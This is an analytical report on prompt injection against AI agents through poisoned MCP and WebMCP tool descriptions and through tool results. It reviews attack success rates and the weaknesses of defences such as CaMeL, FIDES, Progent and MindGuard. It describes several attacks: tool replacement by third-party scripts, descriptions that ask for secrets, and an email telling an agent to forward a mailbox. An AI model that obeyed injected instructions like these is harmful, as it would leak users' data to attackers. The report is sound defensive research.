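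Microsoft rejected a report about its agent framework AutoGen, which is separate from AG2 and was not among the 12 tested. It argued that an attacker would already need to control an MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench* does tell developers to connect only to trusted servers. The company deepset gave a similar answer for its framework Haystack, saying that users should vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

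The argument from trust is strongest for servers that run on the user's own machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the development kits do not protect a client from a malicious local server, because such a server can already run any code. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their malicious server locally, so a real attacker in that position could have read the secret file without misleading the agent. A remote server has no such access, so a poisoned description may be its operator's only way to reach the user's files. The agent would receive the same text in the same form from either kind of server.

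CrewAI, one of the tested frameworks, warns in its documentation about prompt injection through tool metadata, but its main advice is still to avoid servers that the user doesn't fully trust. Such advice assumes that users can judge whether a server is trustworthy, and that an approved server won't become malicious later.

Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum", in which the people behind each layer leave the problem to another layer. But five reports are a small sample, and several of the answers point to the same people, those who build the application and choose its servers. They can pin descriptions and restrict permissions themselves, though the frameworks give them little help.

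### Poisoned tools on web pages

Tools that web pages offer through WebMCP are harder to trust, because one page can contain code from several companies. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls a third-party script, such as an advertising component, on an otherwise legitimate page. The script can add tools to the page or replace the site's own while an agent is working.

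The experiments tested three models on four tasks: finding an article, sending a sales report, buying goods and updating a driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool, which immediately sent task data to the attacker.

| What the attacker did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a real tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
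| Claimed a real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool with instructions in its description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Hid the instructions in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined both approaches | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool worked on almost every attempt because the model called the tool by name and had no way to tell that it had reached the attacker's version. A better model would not help much, and older models did about equally badly. Poisoned descriptions worked less often, but the user's task usually still finished, so a victim would have less reason to notice. Task completion rates were low for replaced tools partly because of how the researchers built them. A more careful attacker could return a plausible result and let the task continue.

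Lee and colleagues also tested harmful tools that carry the read-only label, `readOnlyHint`. In a test that varied one part of the metadata at a time, a tool with only this label had an average success rate of 87%, against 0% for a neutral tool. But in the full set of experiments, the success rate with this label alone was only 6%.

The 87% figure is probably weak evidence of the label's effect. The neutral tool had a bland name, while the labelled one had a name suggesting a routine company procedure, and Lee and colleagues found that such a name can itself attract calls. A fairer comparison is between two tools in the same test that shared a name and a poisoned description. Adding the label raised the average from 93% to 100%, entirely because Gemini went from 80% to 100%. A single run could account for that increase, since all the per-model results in that test are multiples of 20%, which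 is consistent with as few as five runs each.

A false label can mislead the host even if it doesn't affect the model. Chrome for Developers advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly indicates otherwise. That advice is safe only if the host also checks who wrote the label.

Lee and colleagues then tried two defences. One tied each tool name to the source that first registered it and rejected later tools with the same name from other sources. The other limited what data an agent could pass to tools from outside the site. Together, they reduced the success rate to 0% in all five conditions, with little effect on the users' tasks. Most agents still called the tool they had been steered towards, but no data reached the attacker. This suggests that ordinary code can prevent a leak even when the model is fooled. However, the researchers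 did not revise the attacks to get around the defences, and they simulated the checks outside the browser.

The experiments also used a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, so the rates may differ in a real browser. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) later tested weaknesses of the draft standard in a real browser environment. One was that a page's tools can remain available after the user moves to a different part of the site.

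### What a low success rate measures

All of these attacks were fixed, meaning the researchers wrote them in advance and did not revise them for each model. A fixed attack can fail because the model is resistant or because the attack is poorly suited to where it is placed. Wang and colleagues showed the second by moving attacks designed for tool results into tool descriptions. One Qwen3 model with reasoning on would have looked almost immune if tested only with these attacks, which succeeded 0.1% of the time. Attacks written for descriptions succeeded against it 41.8% of the time.

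The mix of attacks also affects the average success rate. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, 26 of the 45 scenarios were in one class, poisoned descriptions, which succeeded 27.2% of the time. Attacks on how the agent fills in a tool's inputs succeeded 51.9% of the time, and one class never succeeded in 209 trials. If each of the 14 classes in their results had counted equally, the overall rate would have been 17.8% instead of 22.9%. Neither number is an estimate of how often a real attack would work, because nobody knows which attacks real attackers use.

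Models also change quickly. MCPTox covers models from 2025 and earlier, and even the July 2026 experiment came before Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol. Eight of Shaikh and Montaruli's 18 models had no dated version number, so repeating the experiment with the same model names could test different models.

A model may have learned to recognise these particular attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, some of them public for more than a year, and acknowledge that a model's rate may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks during training. Opus 4.8 could have refused because a tool description should not request a secret, or because the text resembled examples it had seen before.

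Opus 4.8 did far worse in Anthropic's September coding test, where more than half of the stronger attacker's attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and all the successful attempts involved that model. That test used different tasks and put its attacks in tool results, so familiarity is not the only possible reason for the gap. But the 1.5% in Shaikh and Montaruli's table clearly does not show how often Opus 4.8 obeys injected instructions in general.

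## Tests of checks on what a tool description says

A valid signature shows who published a tool description and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can sign a dishonest description, so someone still has to judge the content. Users cannot always do this by reading it, because the text they approve can differ from the text the model receives. Rashidi (2026) showed this gap across three independent server implementations. Simple pattern matching is not enough either, since Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner let through 25 of their 45 attack scenarios.

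Researchers have tested several stronger checks. Some use the tool's code as evidence, because the code determines what the tool does, regardless of its description.

### Writing a new description from the code

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the publisher's description and generates a new one from the tool's source code, so any instruction hidden in the old text should disappear. The method also targets milder manipulation, where a publisher exaggerates a tool's quality so that agents choose it over its competitors. Such a description may contain no suspicious instruction for a scanner to find.

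The system, also called TRUSTDESC, first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and follows its calls to other functions in the same code. A language model then removes any code that the tool can never reach. In one spreadsheet server, for example, a shared function could apply custom styles to charts, but the chart tool never passed it a style. Without the removal step, even Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly reported that the tool supported custom styles.

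A publisher could put misleading text in the code too, so the system deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words from names. A model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code.

Finally, the system tests the draft by turning each checkable claim into a small task, having an agent attempt it, and asking another model whether the log supports the claim. One draft said that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The tool returned an error when the agent entered a formula without one, so the system corrected the description.

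Ye and colleagues drew 20 MCP servers at random from a public list, dropped eight that were remote or needed paid accounts, and evaluated 52 tools from the remaining 12. An agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%) with the original descriptions and an average of 182.5 (87.7%) with the generated ones. This is a gain of 3.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline reports as a relative improvement of 4.3%. Half the tasks came from the generated descriptions, so the test may have slightly favoured them, but the result is still good evidence that replacing descriptions this way does not make tools harder to use.

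The time and cost depend on the model that writes the descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds and $0.013 per tool, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took 52 seconds and $0.106, and GPT-5.2 was slowest at 97 seconds. Describing 10,000 tools would cost between $130 and $1,060. Gemini would need about 71 hours to process them one at a time, though the work can run in parallel. A tool's description has to be generated again only if its code changes.

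There is less evidence on security. Ye and colleagues tested the system on seven publicly known poisoned tools, and none of the harmful or misleading wording appeared in the new descriptions. This result is largely expected, because the system does not base the new description on the old one. They compared the texts by hand and did not run agents with them.

Ye and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. For 12 tools, a model renamed parts of the code in a copy to make it sound better than the otherwise equivalent original, and revised the names over 15 rounds. An agent with no preference would choose the copy half the time. The measured rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4% with no upward trend, which they interpret as resilience. Each round probably had fewer than 50 choices, judging by these percentages, so chance alone could move the rate by about 14 points in either direction and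 hide a modest advantage for the attacker. The test also measured only which tool the agent chose, not whether an attacker could get instructions into the new description through the code.

TRUSTDESC needs source code, so it cannot help with a remote server whose code is private. It also assumes that the code is not malicious, and leaves detecting malicious code to malware scanners. That assumption would have failed for postmark-mcp, where one added line copied every email to an outsider. A description generated from the malicious version might have mentioned the copying, but Ye and colleagues did not test such cases.

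### Comparing the description with the code

A less drastic option is to keep the publisher's description and check it against the code. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) does this with two requests to a language model. In the first, the model summarises what the code does without relying on the description. In the second, it compares that summary with the description and decides whether they match. The check flags the tool if the description contains an action or requirement that the code does not support.

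The test set had 503 tools, of which 126 were harmless and 377 had attack text inserted into their descriptions. The best of five models, Qwen3-14B, classified 93.8% of the tools correctly, but a check that flagged every tool would score 75%.

The paper's error figures are slightly inconsistent. Its results table gives a 3.5% miss rate and a 12.7% false-alarm rate, which imply about 13 missed attacks and 16 false alarms, and so an accuracy of 94.2%. The error analysis lists 16 missed attacks (4.2%) and 15 false alarms (11.9%), which match the reported accuracy of 93.8%. The table's average recall of 91.1% fits neither set of counts, since both would give 91.9%. The discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion, but the exact rates are uncertain.

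In 14 of the 15 false alarms, a harmless description described more than the code did, often because the benchmark contained a simplified version of the tool. Most of the missed attacks were instructions that the checking model overlooked. In two cases, the injected text disrupted the checking model, which then failed to produce a readable verdict. A host could block any tool whose verdict is unreadable, but the checking model is still exposed to the same kind of attack as the agent.

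Song and colleagues compared their method with existing detectors that read only the description. PromptArmor flagged only 1.6% of the harmless tools but missed 60.7% of the attacks. Another detector, which asked a model to look for injected instructions, caught every attack but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless tools. The new method's access to the code may explain much of its advantage over both. Its miss rate also depended on the model used, reaching 56.2% of attacks with Mistral-7B and 98.1% with the older Vicuna-7B. The study tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

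The method assumes that the attacker controls the description but not the code, and that the defender can read the code. These assumptions could fit someone who tampers with a registry listing, but not a hostile publisher, who writes both the description and the code and can make them agree. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their check would pass a harmful tool with an accurate description, and that misleading comments or deliberately obscure code might make it give the wrong result. They did not test an attacker who adapts, and they do not report speed or cost.

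Mismatches are also common in tools that nobody has attacked. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and flagged 1,907 of the tools (9.9%). About a third of the servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. According to its description, one tool asked for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. In the largest group, 35.4% of the mismatches, the description listed features that the code did not have. Such errors can come from outdated documentation or unfinished work, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack.

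Shi and colleagues' checker asks a model whether the description and code agree, then separately whether they disagree. If the answers conflict, a third request decides between them. The wording of the question had a large effect. On 400 real, hand-labelled tools, asking only the first question found 47.2% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but about a fifth of the flags were wrong. The full procedure found 97.5%, and 96% of its flags were correct.

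The 97.5% probably overstates the share of mismatches the checker finds in practice, because it had already flagged half of the 400 tools. Five of the 200 tools it had passed were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and found about 83% of the total.

Shi and colleagues also count effects that the description omits, such as sending data elsewhere. Their checker found all 40 undisclosed data leaks in a set of constructed examples. A similar check on the malicious version of postmark-mcp could have exposed the hidden copy. Song and colleagues' instructions focus on the reverse problem, where a description asks for something the code does not do.

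### Measuring influence inside the model

Some checks do not need the tool's code. MindGuard, from *MINDGUARD* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), examines the model while it is deciding on a tool call. Some of the team also worked on the MCPTox benchmark. MindGuard uses attention scores, the weights a language model computes to determine how much each earlier token contributes to its processing of the current one.

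In the attacks MindGuard targets, the poisoned tool makes the agent misuse a legitimate tool. The researchers noticed that the poisoned tool's description then received unusually strong attention, even though the agent never called that tool. In a normal call, attention was mostly on the user's request and the description of the tool being called.

MindGuard divides the context into the user's request, the individual tool descriptions and any earlier results. It removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the squares of the remaining attention scores to estimate each part's influence on the call. It calculates influence on the choice of tool separately from influence on the inputs, so that it can also detect an altered email recipient. For each uncalled tool, it then computes:

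influence ratio = influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

If these influences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the call and identify the uncalled tool as the likely source.

The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning:

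| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms with a poisoned description in context | False alarms with no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The samples were fairly small. The 91.2% for this model represents 62 of only 68 successful attacks. The 0.0% comes from 479 harmless calls, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The paper's headline figure of 94% to 99% average precision, which summarises performance across thresholds, comes from the easier comparison with harmless contexts. When every context contained a poisoned description, average precision ranged from 81.6% to 98.1% across the models.

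MindGuard is fast because it reuses scores the model has already computed. It added less than a second per call and made no extra model requests. But the defender must be able to read those scores. Model providers and people running open models can do so, while a company that uses a closed model through its provider's interface normally cannot.

The test also left out calls to the poisoned tool itself, on the assumption that a permission system would stop them. This omission is significant because many of the successful attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment involved a call to a tool on the malicious server. MindGuard may also have trouble with harmless tools whose descriptions refer to one another, since instructions in one tool's description about when to use another should also influence the call.

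Wang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle to change the model's decision without attracting attention, especially if the attacker could not see the scores. They present this as a heuristic argument and did not test it.

### Combining several layers

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, combine three defences. A signature check rejects tool descriptions changed since approval. A second language model then judges from the description whether the tool would be safe to use. While the agent runs, fixed rules block known risky patterns.

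The researchers tested three models on a simulated company assistant with tools for email, documents, calendars and files. The attacks made small changes to otherwise plausible tool descriptions, for example to encourage the agent to include more information about the user than the task required. The next table gives the results for each defence alone and for all of them together, which the paper calls the full stack.

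| Defence | Trials with an unsafe call | Harmless calls blocked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.8 seconds |
| Format check | 34% | 9% | 4.9 seconds |
| Permission check | 31% | 12% | 5.0 seconds |
| Signature check | 29% | 9% | 5.1 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 27% | 14% | 5.5 seconds |
| Vetting by a model | 22% | 19% | 5.9 seconds |
| Full stack | 15% | 22% | 6.5 seconds |

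Vetting alone reduced unsafe calls by 14 percentage points, two-thirds of the full stack's 21-point reduction. The signature check alone reduced them by seven points, and the fixed rules by nine. The five separate reductions total 37 points, so the defences must often have stopped the same attacks. Going from vetting alone to the full stack prevented unsafe calls in another 7% of trials, but also blocked another 3% of harmless calls and added about 0.6 seconds.

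The false-alarm figures need some caution because two other tables in the paper give different false-alarm rates for the same defences, even though the block rates are identical. For vetting, one table gives 28.2% and the other 18.8%. In every row of the second table, the false-alarm rate and the task success rate add up to exactly 100%, so its false-alarm rate may include every failed task, even those that failed for other reasons.

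In one of the paper's tests, an automated attacker searched for more effective prompts, making 50 attempts per task. GPT-5.3's block rate for poisoned tools fell from 60% to 45%. The attacker changed the wording of the prompt, not the tool description, and the paper does not report a test of this kind on the full stack.

### How the methods compare

The error rates below come from different attacks and definitions of success, so they do not rank the methods.

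| Method | What the defender must see | Errors that let attacks through | Errors that affect harmless use | Speed | Adaptive attacker tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: new description | Source code | None in 7 known examples | Does not flag tools; task success rose from 84.1% to 87.7% | 26 to 97 seconds per tool | Yes, but only to influence tool choice |
| Song and colleagues: comparison with code | Description and source code | 3.5% or 4.2% of attacks missed | 11.9% or 12.7% of tools flagged | Not reported | No |
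| Wang and colleagues: MindGuard, Qwen3-8B, threshold 0.9 | Attention scores inside the model | 8.8% of attacks missed | 0.9% of calls with a poisoned description present, 0.0% without | Under 1 second per call | No |
| Jamshidi and colleagues: full stack | Description, signature and proposed call | Unsafe call in 15% of trials | 22% of calls blocked | 1.7 seconds added per response | Not against the full stack |

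A registry would run a code comparison once for each version of a tool, whereas MindGuard checks every call. MindGuard's false-alarm rate in harmless contexts was 0.4% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, at the same threshold. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would trigger almost one false alarm daily.

### False alarms in a registry of 10,000 tools

Suppose that 10 of a registry's 10,000 tools are hostile, an illustrative number that is probably too high given how few suspicious descriptions Li and Gao found in public registries. A check with a 3.5% miss rate and a 12.7% false-alarm rate should catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 1,269 of the 9,990 harmless tools, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Reviewing the flagged tools at five minutes each would take more than 100 hours.

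| False-alarm rate | Harmless tools flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7% | 1,269 | 0.8% |
| 1.13% | 113 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |

*SkillGate* (2026) reports the middle rate for its own detector on 1,500 harmless skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents. Two other detectors flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the same files. Detectors can do just as poorly on actual tools. In *MalTool* (2026), two scanners typically flagged between 30% and more than 50% of harmless tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

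False alarms occur partly because descriptions of powerful tools can sound dangerous. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes false alarms from a Cisco product to a model that classified tools using their descriptions but not their code. Ordinary descriptions can also resemble subtle attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues found wording they considered risky in 24.5% of the 420 such descriptions they collected from public examples and templates.

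Requiring several scanners to agree reduces the number of flags but may discard correct ones. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings in a registry of agent skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings (39%), but all three agreed on only 446 (0.7%). A scanner that reports few problems may still be inaccurate. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a scanner that compared descriptions with code made only two reports on a sample of 100 servers, and both were false.

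At the rate Shi and colleagues measured, even a perfect detector of mismatches would flag about 1,000 of the 10,000 tools. A detector limited to advertised features that the code lacks would still flag about 350. These flags would correctly identify inaccurate descriptions, but most of the flagged tools would not come from attackers. Shi and colleagues suggest that registries display consistency labels and reject tools with clear mismatches, unsupported claims or important undisclosed side effects. Such a rule would give developers a reason to correct their descriptions, but it would keep out many tools from honest developers until they did.

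The same error rate is easier to manage in a smaller collection. At 12.7%, a company that checks 50 tools before approving them would expect about six false alarms, few enough to investigate properly. If it also pins the approved descriptions and software packages, it does not need to repeat the check until one of them changes.

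## Defences against instructions hidden in tool results

A legitimate mail tool with a signed, pinned and accurate description will still deliver a stranger's email word for word, including any instructions in it. Developers can train the model to treat such text differently, screen the text before the model reads it, or restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Only restrictions enforced by ordinary code can come with guarantees, because training and screening depend on a model handling the text correctly.

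### Training and marking

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they often give a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and third parties. It proposed training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order, from most to least trusted, as system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool results.

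Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. For each source i, in order of trust, let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy its instructions. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any responses; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model should therefore follow a less trusted instruction only if it can do so without breaking a more trusted one. Suppose the developer forbids sending mail outside the company, the user asks for a summary, and an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The model should ignore that instruction because it conflicts with the developer's rule. Without the rule, there would be no conflict, because the model could write the summary and also forward the mailbox. OpenAI also wants its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but this requires the model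 to identify which ones are malicious.

OpenAI teaches the ranking by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Each example in the IH-Challenge dataset has a simple instruction from a trusted source, such as to answer only "yes" or "no". An attacking model writes a message from a less trusted source to try to make the trained model break that instruction, then tests and revises the message. A short program checks the response, so the reward doesn't depend on another model's assessment. Some examples are harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise get rewards by refusing everything.

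The ranking is only learned behaviour, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to lower-priority requests.

Marking outside text helps the model recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes delimiting, in which the host puts symbols around a document and tells the model not to obey any instructions between them. In datamarking, the host repeats a symbol throughout the document. A version tested on Google's Gemini inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that tend to trigger injections. The model may not have learned to treat marked text only as data.

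### Screening text before the model reads it

A host can also pass tool results through a classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a text contains injected instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields does this for documents, web pages and emails (Microsoft, 2025). If the classifier flags a result, the host can withhold it, remove the suspicious part or warn the user.

Emails often contain legitimate instructions, which makes malicious ones hard to filter out. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer" may be a request the user wants the agent to act on, or it may come from an attacker. Some filters therefore process the user's request together with the outside text. This helps when the user wants a summary, because the agent doesn't need to follow any instructions in the email, but it helps less when the user has asked the agent to do whatever the email says.

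*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters and marking both act on the surface form of a text, so an attacker can reword an injection without changing its aim. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that injected text can also manipulate a screening model.

Layering these defences reduces risk. As a hypothetical example, if a model obeys 5% of injected instructions and a classifier misses 10% of them, only 0.5% succeed, provided the two fail independently. Independence is unlikely, because text that reads like an ordinary email may get past both. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the lack of a guarantee to the model having no boundary between instructions and data, though they don't claim that such defences always fail. Microsoft (2025) combines marking and classifiers with user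 consent and fixed blocking rules, which limit the damage when an attack gets through.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a label, without reading it.

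Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this idea. The privileged model, here called the planner, turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Priya's address in the latest email and remind her about Monday's meeting, a task much like one in Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The plan might look like this:

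```python
message = fetch_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Priya's address?", message, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Monday", body="A reminder that we meet on Monday.")
```

Now suppose that the email also contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

The first line fetches the email, including that sentence. A typical agent would read the email with all its tools available. In CaMeL, an interpreter (ordinary software that runs the plan) stores the email in the variable `message` without showing it to the planner. The interpreter also tags the variable to record where its value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

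On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and may try to obey the instruction hidden in it. But the model has no tool for forwarding mail, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. The attempt to forward the mailbox fails because the plan has no step for forwarding it, and text in the email cannot change the plan.

The email can still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of Priya's, and the interpreter cannot detect the error. But the interpreter records that the value came from an email, so it treats the address as untrusted. Before running the third line, it applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a function that receives the tool call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the system sends the email without asking the user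 only if the address is trusted under the user's policies. Otherwise it can ask the user.

If the user approves the wrong address, a stranger receives a reminder about a meeting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows with a similar example that the email cannot change the reminder's subject or body, because the planner wrote them. The damage is greater if the plan sends something valuable. In an example from DeepMind's paper, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and a file of meeting notes contains both the document's name and Bob's address. Anyone who can edit the notes could redirect the document. Willison's original design would allow this, which is why CaMeL adds tags and policies. Even with these, a policy that checks only whether an address is familiar could let the document go to the wrong colleague.

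### What a fixed plan leaves open

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's existing branches run, but cannot add new ones. For example, if the plan accepts invitations from customers and declines all others, a false answer about whether the sender is a customer changes whether the invitation is accepted.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering" and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent's plan needs many branches, for example to close a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click it, and the plan permits the click. Policies are less useful here because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

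A plan written in advance cannot handle a task whose steps are in the outside text. For example, if a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list emailed by a colleague, the planner cannot list the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such designs.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the plan reaches a tool call, so a long task may fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension, CaMeLoT, that checks the plan before any tool runs. It models the paths the plan could take and tests them against rules, such as never sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values still need checking while the plan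 runs.

The protection can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarised, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent's planner never read the instruction. The notification agent's planner did, because the summary was part of the request it received, and it treats every request as coming from its user. It added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

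All three agents ran CaMeL, but without data policies. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions.

### FIDES: labelling data and restricting its flow

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels, so anything that includes untrusted data becomes untrusted. Similarly, if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A model's output takes the combined labels of everything the model read, because it is hard to know which parts influenced the output.

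Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows consequential actions, such as sending email, only if untrusted data had no part in choosing them. Another allows data to be sent only to people who have permission to read it. This confidentiality policy limits the damage even when an injected instruction has misled the agent.

Used alone, these rules would stop most mail assistants from working, because the first email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores an untrusted result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner chooses one step at a time, unlike CaMeL's, and can read trusted results as they arrive. To send someone a summary of recent emails, the planner has a quarantined model write the summary, then passes it on using the variable's name. The policy can accept untrusted text in the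 body of a message but require a trusted recipient. This would block the reminder to Priya, because her address comes from an email.

When the planner needs information about the hidden data, it can query a quarantined model that must answer in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice among eight options at most three, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy may therefore accept a short answer from an untrusted source. A manipulated yes-or-no answer can still do harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

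The labels do not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a private message mentions an illness, the booking reveals that the message mentions one, even though none of its text leaves the system. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

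Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could add FIDES to agents built with the company's Agent Framework. FIDES spreads labels automatically through tool calls, but the initial labels have to be correct. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They also note that an attacker can trick a user into pasting hostile text, which a system that trusts its user would accept.

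### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing how it plans. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its inputs, and allows or forbids the matching calls. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and the list of available tools. This lets Progent handle the emailed to-do list that CaMeL could not plan for. The first policy allows only a search for the colleague's email. The list contains a request to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes a policy that also allows the agent to read twenty emails and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, another update restricts posts to that name.

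One of the twenty emails contains an instruction for the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent can then continue the summary.

The model that updates the rules also reads these emails, so an attacker might persuade it to add the missing permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns of this, apparently with an earlier version of Progent in mind. In the current version, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

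A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A proposal that would allow even one new call needs approval from a person or a preset rule, so the agent's permissions can shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. In the example, the to-do list and the hostile email can both lead to a request for more permissions, and the approver has to tell the two requests apart. If the host approves every request, the check gives no protection.

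Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. An injected instruction could still distort the Slack summary or steer a shopping agent towards one seller's product. Progent also does not check the agent's written answers. It is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools, whereas Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent.

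### Plans made from poisoned descriptions

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a secure plan as one based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, in which they include tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues also treat the descriptions as trusted. But outside publishers write many of these descriptions, and the planner needs them to know which tools it can use. Wang and colleagues, who developed MindGuard, argue that a poisoned description therefore undermines such designs before the agent reads any tool results.

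In the task with Priya, a poisoned description of another tool could lead the planner to add an outside recipient to the reminder. The address would then appear in the plan as a fixed value, which CaMeLoT's rules treat as trusted, and the interpreter would run the plan with the attacker's change included. A policy on who may read the data could still prevent some leaks, but one that only checks whether the recipient is trusted would not.

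Labelling the description as untrusted does not solve this. In FIDES's formal model, a model's output takes the labels of both the tool definitions and the conversation. One untrusted definition would therefore make every proposed action untrusted, and the agent could do nothing consequential.

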